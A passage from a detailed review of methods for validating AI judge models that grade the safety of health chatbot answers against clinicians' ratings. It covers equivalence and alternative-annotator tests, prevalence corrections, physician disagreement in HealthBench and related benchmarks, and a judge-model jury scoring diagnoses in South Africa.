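The standard is easy to meet when doctors often disagree. If two doctors' safety verdicts had a kappa of 0.42, the evaluator in the example would meet the standard while missing half of the unsafe responses. The standard also treats all disagreements as equally serious. The kappas could be equal even if the doctors differed mainly over borderline answers while the evaluator missed drug interactions.

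Researchers can also use an equivalence test, for which they decide in advance how large a difference between the evaluator and doctors they will tolerate. This prevents the common mistake of concluding that there is no difference because none was statistically significant, when the sample was too small to detect one. A small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

Williams and colleagues used such limits in Rwanda. Across all criteria, the ratio of the judge model's odds of giving a higher score to the doctors' odds had to be between 0.8 and 1.25. On each criterion, the judge model's expected score had to be within 0.2 points of the doctors'. They called a judge model equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that the true difference was inside the limits, lenient if there was a 95% probability that it was above them, and harsh if there was a 95% probability that it was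 below them. They called any other result inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.1's overall odds ratio of 0.88 was inside the limits, but its 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 1.08, so it did not count as equivalent.

These tests compare averages, so an evaluator can pass while misjudging individual responses. In the safety example, the evaluator flags 6% of responses and the clinicians flag 5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so the evaluator would pass a test with limits of ±3 points, but an evaluator that flagged 50 responses at random would also pass.

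Researchers could instead require the whole 95% confidence interval for recall to lie above 90%. With only 50 unsafe responses in the sample, the evaluator would have to catch all 50 to meet that requirement.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a judge model can stand in for a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 responses. With three doctors it works like this:

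1. Leave out one doctor. For each response, see whether the evaluator or the absent doctor comes closer to the verdicts of the other two. A tie counts as a success for both.
2. Calculate the evaluator's success rate and the absent doctor's success rate over all the responses.
3. The evaluator beats that doctor if its success rate is significantly higher than the doctor's rate minus an allowance, ε.
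4. Repeat this for the other doctors, with a correction for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is there because a judge model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. An evaluator can therefore do noticeably worse than the doctors and still pass. The allowance is also largest where human raters are most expensive, which in medicine tends to be where mistakes are most dangerous. Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of mistakes should influence the choice of ε, and that high-stakes fields can require the evaluator to beat more than half of the raters.

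A more basic problem arises when most responses deserve the same verdict. Suppose three doctors agree on all 1,000 responses in the example. An evaluator that flags nothing ties with the absent doctor on the 950 safe responses and loses on the 50 unsafe ones. Its success rate is 95% against the doctor's 100%, and it passes because the gap is well within the 20-point allowance.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and found something close to it in real data. Experts gave 89% of a set of news summaries a 5 for consistency. The judge model that did best on that criterion, a small one from Mistral, was the only one that gave 5s about as often. Their remedy is to weight the responses so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. With equal weight on safe and unsafe responses, the evaluator that flags nothing has a success rate of 50% and fails. The evaluator in the example, with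 its 50% recall, gets 73% and also fails, though it would have passed the unweighted test easily. But a sample of 100 responses would contain only about five unsafe ones, so half of the weighted result would depend on those five.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, repeatedly draws three human ratings for each response, replaces one with the judge model's, and measures how this changes the panel's chance-corrected agreement. By default, the judge passes only if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Different people can rate different responses, which suits clinicians who have time for only a few each. With the three unanimous doctors, the evaluator that flags nothing would fail because it would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

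Some evidence suggests that the newer test picks out accurate judges. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and instructions on a set of images with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, few of them about health, judge models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings.

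Both tests compare an evaluator only with the raters the researchers recruited. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of raters usually passed, even if it represented the smaller group badly. If most of the raters are general practitioners who overlook a drug interaction, and a few are pharmacists who notice it, an evaluator that also overlooks it will do well. A judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on the screening chatbot's safety ratings was lower than that.

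### Correcting the estimated share of unsafe responses

An evaluator with mediocre recall can still help to answer a different question, which is how many of a chatbot's responses are unsafe overall. The raw share of flagged responses is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the unsafe responses that the evaluator missed. If clinicians grade a random sample, developers can correct for both. The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that the evaluator wrongly flags, and:

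flagged share = unsafe share × recall + safe share × false-positive rate

Solving this for the unsafe share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

unsafe share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

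In the example, recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is 35 ÷ 950, or 3.7%. Suppose the evaluator then grades 100,000 new responses and flags 6% of them. The corrected estimate of the unsafe share is (0.06 − 0.037) ÷ (0.50 − 0.037), or 5%. The correction is small because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. If the evaluator flagged 10% the following month, the corrected figure would be 13.6%. The formula estimates only how many responses are unsafe, so doctors would still have to identify which ones.

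The clinicians' sample must include responses that the evaluator passed. If they check only flagged responses, they can count the false alarms but not the unsafe responses that the evaluator missed. The sample also has to be fairly large. A sample of 200 responses would contain about 10 unsafe ones, and if the evaluator caught 5 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. With that uncertainty alone, the unsafe share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to allocate the human grading to narrow that interval.

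The correction works badly with a poor evaluator, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which is then close to zero. An evaluator with very low recall may flag nothing, as happened in part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The judge model in that study caught only about a fifth of known types of defect. If an evaluator flags nothing and has a false-positive rate of zero, the formula returns zero however many defects there are. A dashboard that shows almost no unsafe responses is therefore reassuring only if someone has measured the evaluator's recall.

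It is also risky to measure recall on one chatbot and reuse the figure for another. Suppose that a second chatbot gives unsafe responses 7% of the time, but words them so smoothly that the evaluator catches only a quarter of them. The evaluator would flag 5.2% of its responses, and the correction based on the first chatbot would lower the estimate to 3.2%. The second chatbot would then look safer than the first, which has a rate of 5%, even though it is more dangerous. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data on biology exam questions, where applying the same correction to two models favored the less accurate one with high confidence.

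Prediction-powered inference is a more general method of combining a few human grades with many automated ones. It starts from the clinicians' own figure and adjusts it:

unsafe share = clinicians' share in the sample + λ × (flagged share of all responses − flagged share in the sample)

In PPI++, a refined version of the method, the weight λ depends on how closely the evaluator's verdicts track the clinicians', so a poor evaluator has little influence. Fiedler found that this version performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge model was weak. The method also works for average scores and other quantities. But a weak evaluator doesn't save clinicians much grading. With the one in the example, the best λ is about 0.39, and the interval is only about 10% narrower than the one from the clinicians' grades alone.

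### One criterion at a time, on fresh cases

Pooling agreement across criteria can hide a failure on the most important one. If the evaluator in the example also graded the 1,000 responses on four easy criteria, such as politeness, and matched the clinicians every time on those, its raw agreement over all five would be 98.8%, even though it would still miss half of the unsafe responses.

Large differences between criteria are common. Calderon and colleagues included two health datasets. In one, raters scored photographs of skin lesions, and all of the judge models passed on color features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which doctors also look for when they suspect melanoma. In the other, experts assessed emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers on ten qualities, and every judge model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the others. A developer could not tell from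 an overall figure which of these verdicts to rely on.

Researchers also need to test rewritten instructions on new cases, because the instructions may partly fit the quirks of the cases and raters used to tune them. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement carries over to new cases. Their judge model scored AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases, using a scale from 0 to 3. A program generated and tested hundreds of variations of the judge's instructions, separately for each of nine criteria, and kept those that produced scores closest to physicians' scores on training cases. The researchers then compared the selected instructions with the best of the original ones on cases the program had not used.

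| Average distance from physicians' scores | Training cases, before | Training cases, after | Unseen cases, before | Unseen cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management plan | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Prioritizing problems | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Clinical safety | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

With the new instructions, the judge model's error fell or stayed the same for all nine criteria on the training cases, but it fell for only four on the unseen cases. The gains for factual grounding and management were large on the unseen cases too. Safety scores improved slightly on the training cases but worsened slightly on the unseen ones, where they were off by about a full point on a four-step scale. That worsening could be noise, since the validation set had only 30 cases. Still, the training cases alone would have suggested that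 the new instructions made the safety scores more accurate.

The same precaution applies to cut-offs and calibration curves. Rouillard and colleagues, for example, fitted their curves on four-fifths of the graded diagnoses and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating the process until they had tested on every fifth. The data should be split by case, not by response. If one chatbot's answer to the warfarin question is in the tuning set and another's is in the test set, the developers may have added a line about blood thinners to the evaluator's instructions after seeing the first answer, and the evaluator will then look better at spotting drug interactions than it is.

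## How far clinicians agree with one another

An evaluator's agreement with clinicians depends partly on the clinicians, who often give different verdicts on the same answer. The largest published set of such verdicts comes from HealthBench. To test its judge model, OpenAI asked physicians whether chatbot replies met 34 general criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas re-analyzed the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one reply. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases, and graders disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

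The physicians agreed in the other 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little below 0.4.

### What lies behind the disputes

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. Harsh or lenient grading therefore explains little of the disagreement, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

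The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between the replies they graded. Some replies warn about bleeding and others don't, so two physicians who agree about every reply will still give a mixture of yes and no verdicts. The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so these differences end up in the remainder. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each part. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement over the same case makes up about 60% of all the variation. Differences between replies that the graders agreed on make up a little under a quarter.

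The disagreement can have two sources. Physicians may weigh a particular case differently. For example, one may fail any reply that suggests ibuprofen to an older patient, while another accepts it if the reply mentions a pharmacist. A physician may also be inconsistent and give a different verdict on another day. How much each source contributes is unknown, because no physician graded the same case twice. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies they had classed as atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas use this result to suggest that inconsistency could make up 20–40% of the remainder, but this is a guess based on a different task.

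They then looked for features that would predict a dispute, mostly without success. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often disputes arose. A model that used the full text of the conversation, reply and criterion predicted disputes no better than chance.

Missing information did make disagreement more likely. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty and what kind. Graders disagreed about as often when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4% of cases) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%), an odds ratio of 1.01. When the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, they disagreed in 28.0% of cases, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty. If the woman with the sore knee doesn't say what medicines she takes, one physician may assume she takes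 none, while another fails the reply for not asking. Test designers can reduce such disagreements by adding the missing facts, though real patients will still leave them out. The gain would also be limited, since these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Physicians also disagreed most about middling replies and mostly agreed about those that were clearly good or clearly bad. Part of this pattern is circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of favorable verdicts, and a reply with half its verdicts favorable is necessarily one that physicians disagreed about. When they left each case's own verdicts out of the measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation.

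In mental health, differences between individual clinicians seem to matter more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rating scale. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across factors. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a coherent clinical philosophy, and these philosophies led them to rate the same responses differently, so more training on the scale might not have helped much.

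Agreement can be higher on a narrower task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) used specific criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, to judge replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Its raters, who were not mental health experts, reached substantial agreement. They may have agreed because the criteria were clear, or because they had no clinical philosophies to apply.

### How studies collect human ratings

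Most studies of health chatbots use far fewer raters than HealthBench did. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded a model's answers. Forty-seven had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Researchers often wrote their own scoring rules, and five studies did not define their criteria at all. "Usefulness" could mean relevance in one study and clarity in another. Some clinicians had to judge how well patients would understand an answer, although patients could have judged this directly. Several studies attributed differences between raters to inadequate training.

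An older and larger review of 142 studies, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), found much the same. The median number of raters was four for patient education and only two for clinical decision support, where errors are probably more dangerous. In 29% of the studies, the report stated that raters did not know whether a person or a model had written an answer. In 14% it stated that they did know, and in 56% it gave no information. It was also unclear whether raters had received adequate training. Five studies used Cohen's kappa and three used the intraclass correlation. Unless many of the others used rarer statistics, readers of most of these studies could not tell whether the raters agreed beyond chance. If an evaluator scores poorly against such ratings, the cause might be the evaluator or unreliable ratings.

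Better instructions do not necessarily solve the problem. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a ten-item grading tool based on 69 publications and three rounds of comments from 23 experts. Its items include accuracy, safety, completeness and recognition of uncertainty. Raters score each item on four levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", starting at the lowest and moving up only if the answer has no flaw that rules out the higher level. Fifteen clinicians tried the tool on 250 responses, including answers to health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, answers for pharmacists, and letters between doctors. Three or four clinicians from the same profession rated each response.

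In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, two raters chose the same level on a four-level scale only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of response. When the researchers merged the levels into "agree" and "disagree", agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that much of the variation was in the strength of an opinion, not its direction. That is true, but high agreement can also arise by chance. Two raters who each approved 90% of responses at random would match 82% of the time, and approval of some of the chatbots was above 90% on most items. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for scales with several levels, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, and it also tends to be high when most ratings are favorable.

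The tool also asks raters to imagine an expert's ideal answer before they score the real one. Eight of the 15 raters were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this, and two clinicians who imagine different ideal answers will tend to give different scores. All 15 were investigators in the study and had the researchers' support, so clinicians who download the tool on their own may agree less.

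### The preferred answer and the safer answer

Researchers can avoid rating scales by asking clinicians which of two answers they prefer. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, examines 18,685 such choices by 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, covering 13 models. The clinicians used MOOVE, a website where they compared two anonymous answers and also scored each from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score means the answer is unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. Models that clinicians often preferred still received many negative scores.

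*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a fuller paper by the same team, extends the analysis to 26,804 choices. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative score for harmlessness 18.0% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B received one only 6.8% of the time but came second from last in preference. Across the 12 models with published figures, there is almost no rank correlation between preference and the rate of negative scores (about −0.06). The comparison is not fair, though, because the models did not all answer the same questions.

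Comparing two answers to the same question avoids that problem, and the conflict is much smaller in these comparisons. In about 5,160 comparisons with complete scores, the preferred answer was safer 54.0% of the time, equally safe 42.0% of the time and less safe 4.0% of the time. When the two answers differed in safety, clinicians preferred the safer one about 93% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores, and a good overall impression could have influenced both.

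The main weakness of preferences is the 42%, because when two answers are equally safe, or equally dangerous, the choice between them has to depend on something else. When Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the clinicians' choices, length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value) of 0.588 against 0.551. They call the first set "surface" features, but completeness hardly belongs there, because an answer that omits a drug interaction can injure someone. Still, preferences can't replace separate grades for safety.

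Clinicians can also disagree when they grade qualities such as safety separately. In a subset of MOOVE comparisons that *MeditronFO* used to test a judge model, clinicians all chose the same overall winner but agreed only weakly on which answer was safer (kappa 0.306).

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

If physicians agree with one another only moderately, it may seem unreasonable to expect an evaluator to agree with them more closely. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar argument about GPT-4.1, OpenAI's judge model, attributing the limit on its performance more to disputes among the physicians than to weakness in the model. Its macro F1 against the HealthBench physicians was 0.709, about as good as the physicians' agreement with one another.

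Such disputes do set a limit, but it is higher than the level of agreement between two physicians. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that each physician finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

agreement between two physicians = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement between a perfect evaluator and one physician = p

Two physicians who are each right 87% of the time agree in about 77% of cases, roughly the HealthBench figure. A perfect evaluator would agree with each of them 87% of the time, because only the physician makes mistakes. It would agree with the majority of three such physicians about 95% of the time.

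Judge models have agreed with clinicians more closely than clinicians agreed with one another. In the MeditronFO study, Google's Gemma-4-31B, used as a judge, had a macro F1 of 0.698 on the HealthBench verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The study also included 1,325 MOOVE comparisons that at least two clinicians had reviewed, and pairs of clinicians agreed on the winner with a kappa of only 0.223. Measured against the most common verdict of the other clinicians, a single clinician reached 0.309 and the judge model 0.361, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

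Such a result doesn't prove that the judge model knows more medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas discuss a similar result from MedHELM, in which a jury of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. They think the jury was probably just more consistent. If each clinician has a few unusual opinions, a judge model that always gives the most typical verdict will agree with the clinicians more than they agree with one another. The calculation above also assumes that physicians make independent errors. When physicians make the same error, an evaluator that also makes it will agree with them more.

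Low agreement among clinicians can also become an excuse for a judge model's errors. One way to check is to look only at cases where the clinicians agreed. On the 576 MOOVE comparisons with a unanimous verdict, Gemma-4-31B gave the same verdict 76.4% of the time (kappa 0.583). Disagreement among those clinicians can't directly explain the other 23.6%. Some of the unanimous verdicts were probably due to chance, since 402 of the 576 comparisons had only two reviewers and clinicians agree so weakly on this task. But a developer who saw only that the judge model had outdone the average clinician would miss these errors.

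### Panels, guidelines and outcomes

A panel of physicians can outvote one member's mistake, and if its members discuss the case, as the pairs of doctors in Rwanda did, one can point out a danger that another missed. Averaging their scores is harder to justify when they disagree on principle. If one psychiatrist wants a chatbot to send a distressed user to a professional at once and another wants it to listen first, a score halfway between theirs represents neither view. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping only unanimous cases, but that removes the difficult ones. Doing so cut the MOOVE comparisons from 1,325 to 576, leaving an easier test than an evaluator will face in use. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases, so that developers can distinguish an evaluator that is wrong from one whose ratings match those of a minority of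 physicians.

If an answer is judged against a published guideline, anyone can look up why it failed. Mutisya and colleagues, in a critique of HealthBench cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, suggest that relying on expert opinion may amplify disagreement, and they would rather use guidelines with dated versions. Yet only 12 of the 71 studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues checked whether answers followed guidelines. Expert ratings are a poor substitute. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, Martini, Schluessel and colleagues had ten geriatricians rate 50 of ChatGPT's answers, and the median accuracy score was 4.32 out of 5. The researchers stress that this score measures how accurate the answers seemed to the geriatricians, not whether they were correct, and recommend checking against guidelines next.

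Guidelines don't fit every patient or place. Four clinicians who reviewed the instructions for generating MeditronFO's training questions narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the right one where newer drugs are unavailable. Many guidelines also cover only one condition. A guideline on knee pain might recommend anti-inflammatory drugs for most patients, and an evaluator that checked only that guideline would approve ibuprofen for a woman on warfarin, despite the added risk of bleeding.

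A patient's eventual outcome does not depend on a rater's opinion. For a question about diagnosis, a later biopsy or operation may settle who was right. Even then, a chatbot should not fail for missing something that nobody could have known from the patient's question. Advice is harder to judge by its results, because patients may ignore it and bad advice often does no harm. A patient wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe for her might take it for a week without bleeding, but the answer would still have been dangerous. Suppose that 1% of patients like her had a serious bleed after following the bad advice, compared with 0.2% after good advice. Researchers would need to follow about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas a pharmacist could spot the mistake by reading the answer once.

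## Studies in which the evaluator had a checklist, an expert answer or a source text

Judge models have agreed most closely with clinicians when given a reference to check responses against. A checklist or an expert's answer supplies facts, such as a drug interaction, that the model would otherwise have to recall.

A diagnosis is especially easy to check. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician compared an evaluator's verdicts on 200 cases with his own, and all but seven matched (96.5%). Most of the mismatches were about how precise a label had to be, for example "pneumonia" versus "possible lung infection or tumor progression". Few questions from patients have an answer as short as a diagnosis, so studies of health chatbots rely more on checklists.

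### HealthBench's judge model

In OpenAI's test against physicians, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, whereas an evaluator that marked every criterion as met would have scored 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. Those percentages are probably F1 scores, because physicians agreed with one another in at least 70% of cases on every theme, while their F1 scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

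That test covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, not its tens of thousands of case-specific ones. Results from *MeditronFO* suggest that a judge model can behave quite differently on the two kinds of criteria. *MeditronFO* used two other judge models to grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published.

| Judge model | Score on general criteria only | Score on the full test |
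|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 90.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90.1% | 69.3% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B looks like a good substitute for GPT-4.1 on the general criteria, but it is 16 points more lenient on the full test. The MeditronFO team had to generate its own answers, but this could explain only a small part of the gap, because OpenAI's published score was only 57.6% even when gpt-oss-120b reasoned at its highest setting. Checking a judge model against physicians on the general criteria alone could therefore miss a large offset on the case-specific ones.

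GPT-4.1 is also not fully consistent with itself. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 graded 1,921 pairs of HealthBench answers twice, on different days. The result (a win, a loss or a tie) was the same both times for 86.9% of pairs. Such changes mostly cancel out in an average over many answers, but they matter to a developer who wants to know whether a particular answer is acceptable.

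### Newer judge models in Japan and China

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of HealthBench's conversations with lay users to Japanese health care. Two physicians independently judged whether an answer to each conversation met the criteria, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the verdicts from nine setups of recent judge models with the 997 final verdicts. The judge models' balanced F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, while the physicians' F1 against each other was 0.756.

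All nine setups agreed with the settled verdicts more often than the two physicians agreed with each other, which was 75.6% of the time. This comparison favors the judge models, because Hisada and colleagues did not compare the physicians with the settled verdicts. If the physicians' errors were independent, each physician would match a correct standard about 86% of the time, which would make the best judge model about as accurate as a single physician.

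*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* makes a fairer comparison. In each of its 159 validation cases, a chatbot interprets a laboratory report, and the criteria are linked to passages in guidelines and other medical texts. The researchers compared the judge model, gpt-oss-120b, with the majority verdict of three senior physicians, and compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth physician breaking ties. Over 1,296 verdicts, the judge model's macro F1 was 0.930 and the physicians' average was 0.904.

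The judge model outscored the average physician on five of the six types of criteria. On the sixth, critical errors such as misusing a diagnostic threshold or altering a patient's test result, it scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it shows that the high overall figure is a poor guide to performance on the errors that matter most for safety. All the answers came from one chatbot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

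The much larger validation of ClinConsensus shows that agreement between physicians can vary a lot from one chatbot to another. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of Chinese physicians apply the 30-item checklists to answers from 11 chatbots on the same 250 cases, which gave 82,500 verdicts per group. The macro F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772, but it was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's answers and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's. The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

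Zheng and colleagues compared three judge models with both groups:

| Judge model | Macro F1 against 90 physicians, mostly residents | Macro F1 against 45 more senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Even without extra training, the far smaller Qwen3-8B matched the physicians slightly better than GPT-5.1 did. Similarly, the best judge in the Japanese study was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that did better with its reasoning mode turned off, while GPT-6.1-Sol came last. A plausible explanation is that a checklist already contains most of the medical knowledge the task requires, so a larger model's extra knowledge adds little.

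GPT-5.1's main problem was that it graded too harshly, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. On a 30-item checklist, that is about 11 criteria instead of 15 or 16. Zheng and colleagues set ClinConsensus's 10-criterion threshold from physicians' grades but apply it to GPT-5.1's grades, so the chatbots face a stricter test than the physicians whose answers defined the threshold. They accept this as a way to keep the scores conservative.

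The trained judge's results may somewhat overstate how well it would do on new cases. Zheng and colleagues tested it on chatbots that were not in its training data, but the training verdicts appear to come from the same 250 cases as the test. The judge could therefore have learned how physicians apply a particular criterion to a particular case, which wouldn't help with a new question. A test on new cases would show how much of the improvement remains.

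### A jury that knew the experts' diagnosis

Rouillard and colleagues gave their judge models an expert answer instead of a checklist. Panels of two specialists studied a total of 300 real cases from South African public hospitals and agreed on their own diagnoses. They then scored one AI-generated diagnosis per case from 1 to 5 on four criteria: the diagnosis itself, the differential diagnosis (other conditions worth considering), the clinical reasoning, and how safe the patient would be if treated accordingly. They also scored 30 diagnoses by the hospitals' doctors.

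The jury consisted of three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning, and the jury's score was the average of their scores. To find out how well people would do the same job, the researchers asked other specialist panels to re-score 30 of the AI diagnoses using the same information.

| Compared with the original panels | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
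|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury: average points too low | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Re-scoring panels: average points too low | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Jury: rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Re-scoring panels: rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The jury scored harshly, but it ranked the diagnoses more like the original panels than the re-scoring panels did. How much more is unclear, because 30 diagnoses are too few to measure the human correlations well. For safety, the 95% interval for the human correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.59. The jury also ranked the systems that had produced the diagnoses much as the panels did. Among the top eight systems, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.78, which means that about nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order.

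Calibration then brought the jury's average scores into line with the panels'. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which applies the jury to newer chatbots, notes that the method removes the difference in averages by construction, so its absence does not show that the jury judges individual cases well. For safety, the typical error (the root mean squared error) fell from about 1.7 points to 1.3, but weighted kappa rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. With a correlation of about 0.5, calibrated scores are only about 14% closer to the panels' scores than they would be if every diagnosis received the same average score. The calibrated jury is therefore much better suited to comparing chatbots than to deciding whether an individual diagnosis is safe.

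Calibration also narrowed the range of scores, because it raised them while the maximum stayed at 5. A hospital that reviewed every diagnosis with a safety score of 2 or less would review fewer after calibration and would need a new cut-off.

### The severe-error rates

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, in which an evaluator scored a diagnosis at least three points higher for safety than the original panel, which had given it 1 or 2. The jury made severe errors on 4.2% of the diagnoses that the original panel had scored 1 or 2, and the re-scoring panels made them on 16.7%. This looks like the study's best evidence for replacing human raters, but the human figure is based on very few cases.

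The study reports these rates without counts, but the counts must be small. The rates for the jury's three members (3.2%, 5.3% and 7.4%) and for the jury itself all fit a total of 95 dangerous diagnoses, of which the jury misjudged four. The re-scoring panels saw only 30 diagnoses, dangerous or not, which included only two of the disputed cases. Their 16.7% must therefore be either one error in six dangerous diagnoses or two in twelve.

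Two in twelve fits the study's other calculations better. Even with that figure, one different verdict would have changed the rate to 8% or 25%, and the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 48%. Most of the jury's interval, about 1% to 10%, falls within that range.

Rouillard and colleagues calculate a 96.3% probability that the jury's true error rate is lower than that of the human re-scoring panels. Their method starts by assuming that every possible error rate is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct verdict to each group. This hardly changes the jury's rate but raises the human rate from 17% to 21%. Fisher's exact test, which makes no such assumption, gives a p-value of about 0.13 when comparing the jury's 4 errors in 95 with the panels' 2 in 12. The jury may well be safer than the panels, but there are too few cases to establish this.

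The jury's low scores also keep its severe-error rate down. If the panel gave a diagnosis a 2 for safety, the jury could make a severe error only by giving it a 5, which its members rarely did. An evaluator that gave every diagnosis a 1 would make no severe errors but would be useless. The 4.2% severe-error rate comes from the uncalibrated scores. Calibration raises the safety scores by almost a point on average, so the calibrated jury might make more severe errors.

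Using three judge models did not help much with these errors. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of those. The jury did slightly worse than o3 alone. Errors by the judge models did not cause every dispute. In one case the panel had overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis that the AI had given, and in another the panel had the patient's age, which affected the treatment, but the jury did not.

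Rouillard and colleagues found no self-preference. After adjusting for differences between cases and between judge models, they estimated that the judge models scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.041 points higher than others. The uncertainty ranges all included zero, and an effect that small would hardly matter on a five-point scale. Having the experts' diagnosis as a reference probably limited any favoritism, so the result may not apply to evaluators without a reference answer.

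### Patient records and earlier judge models

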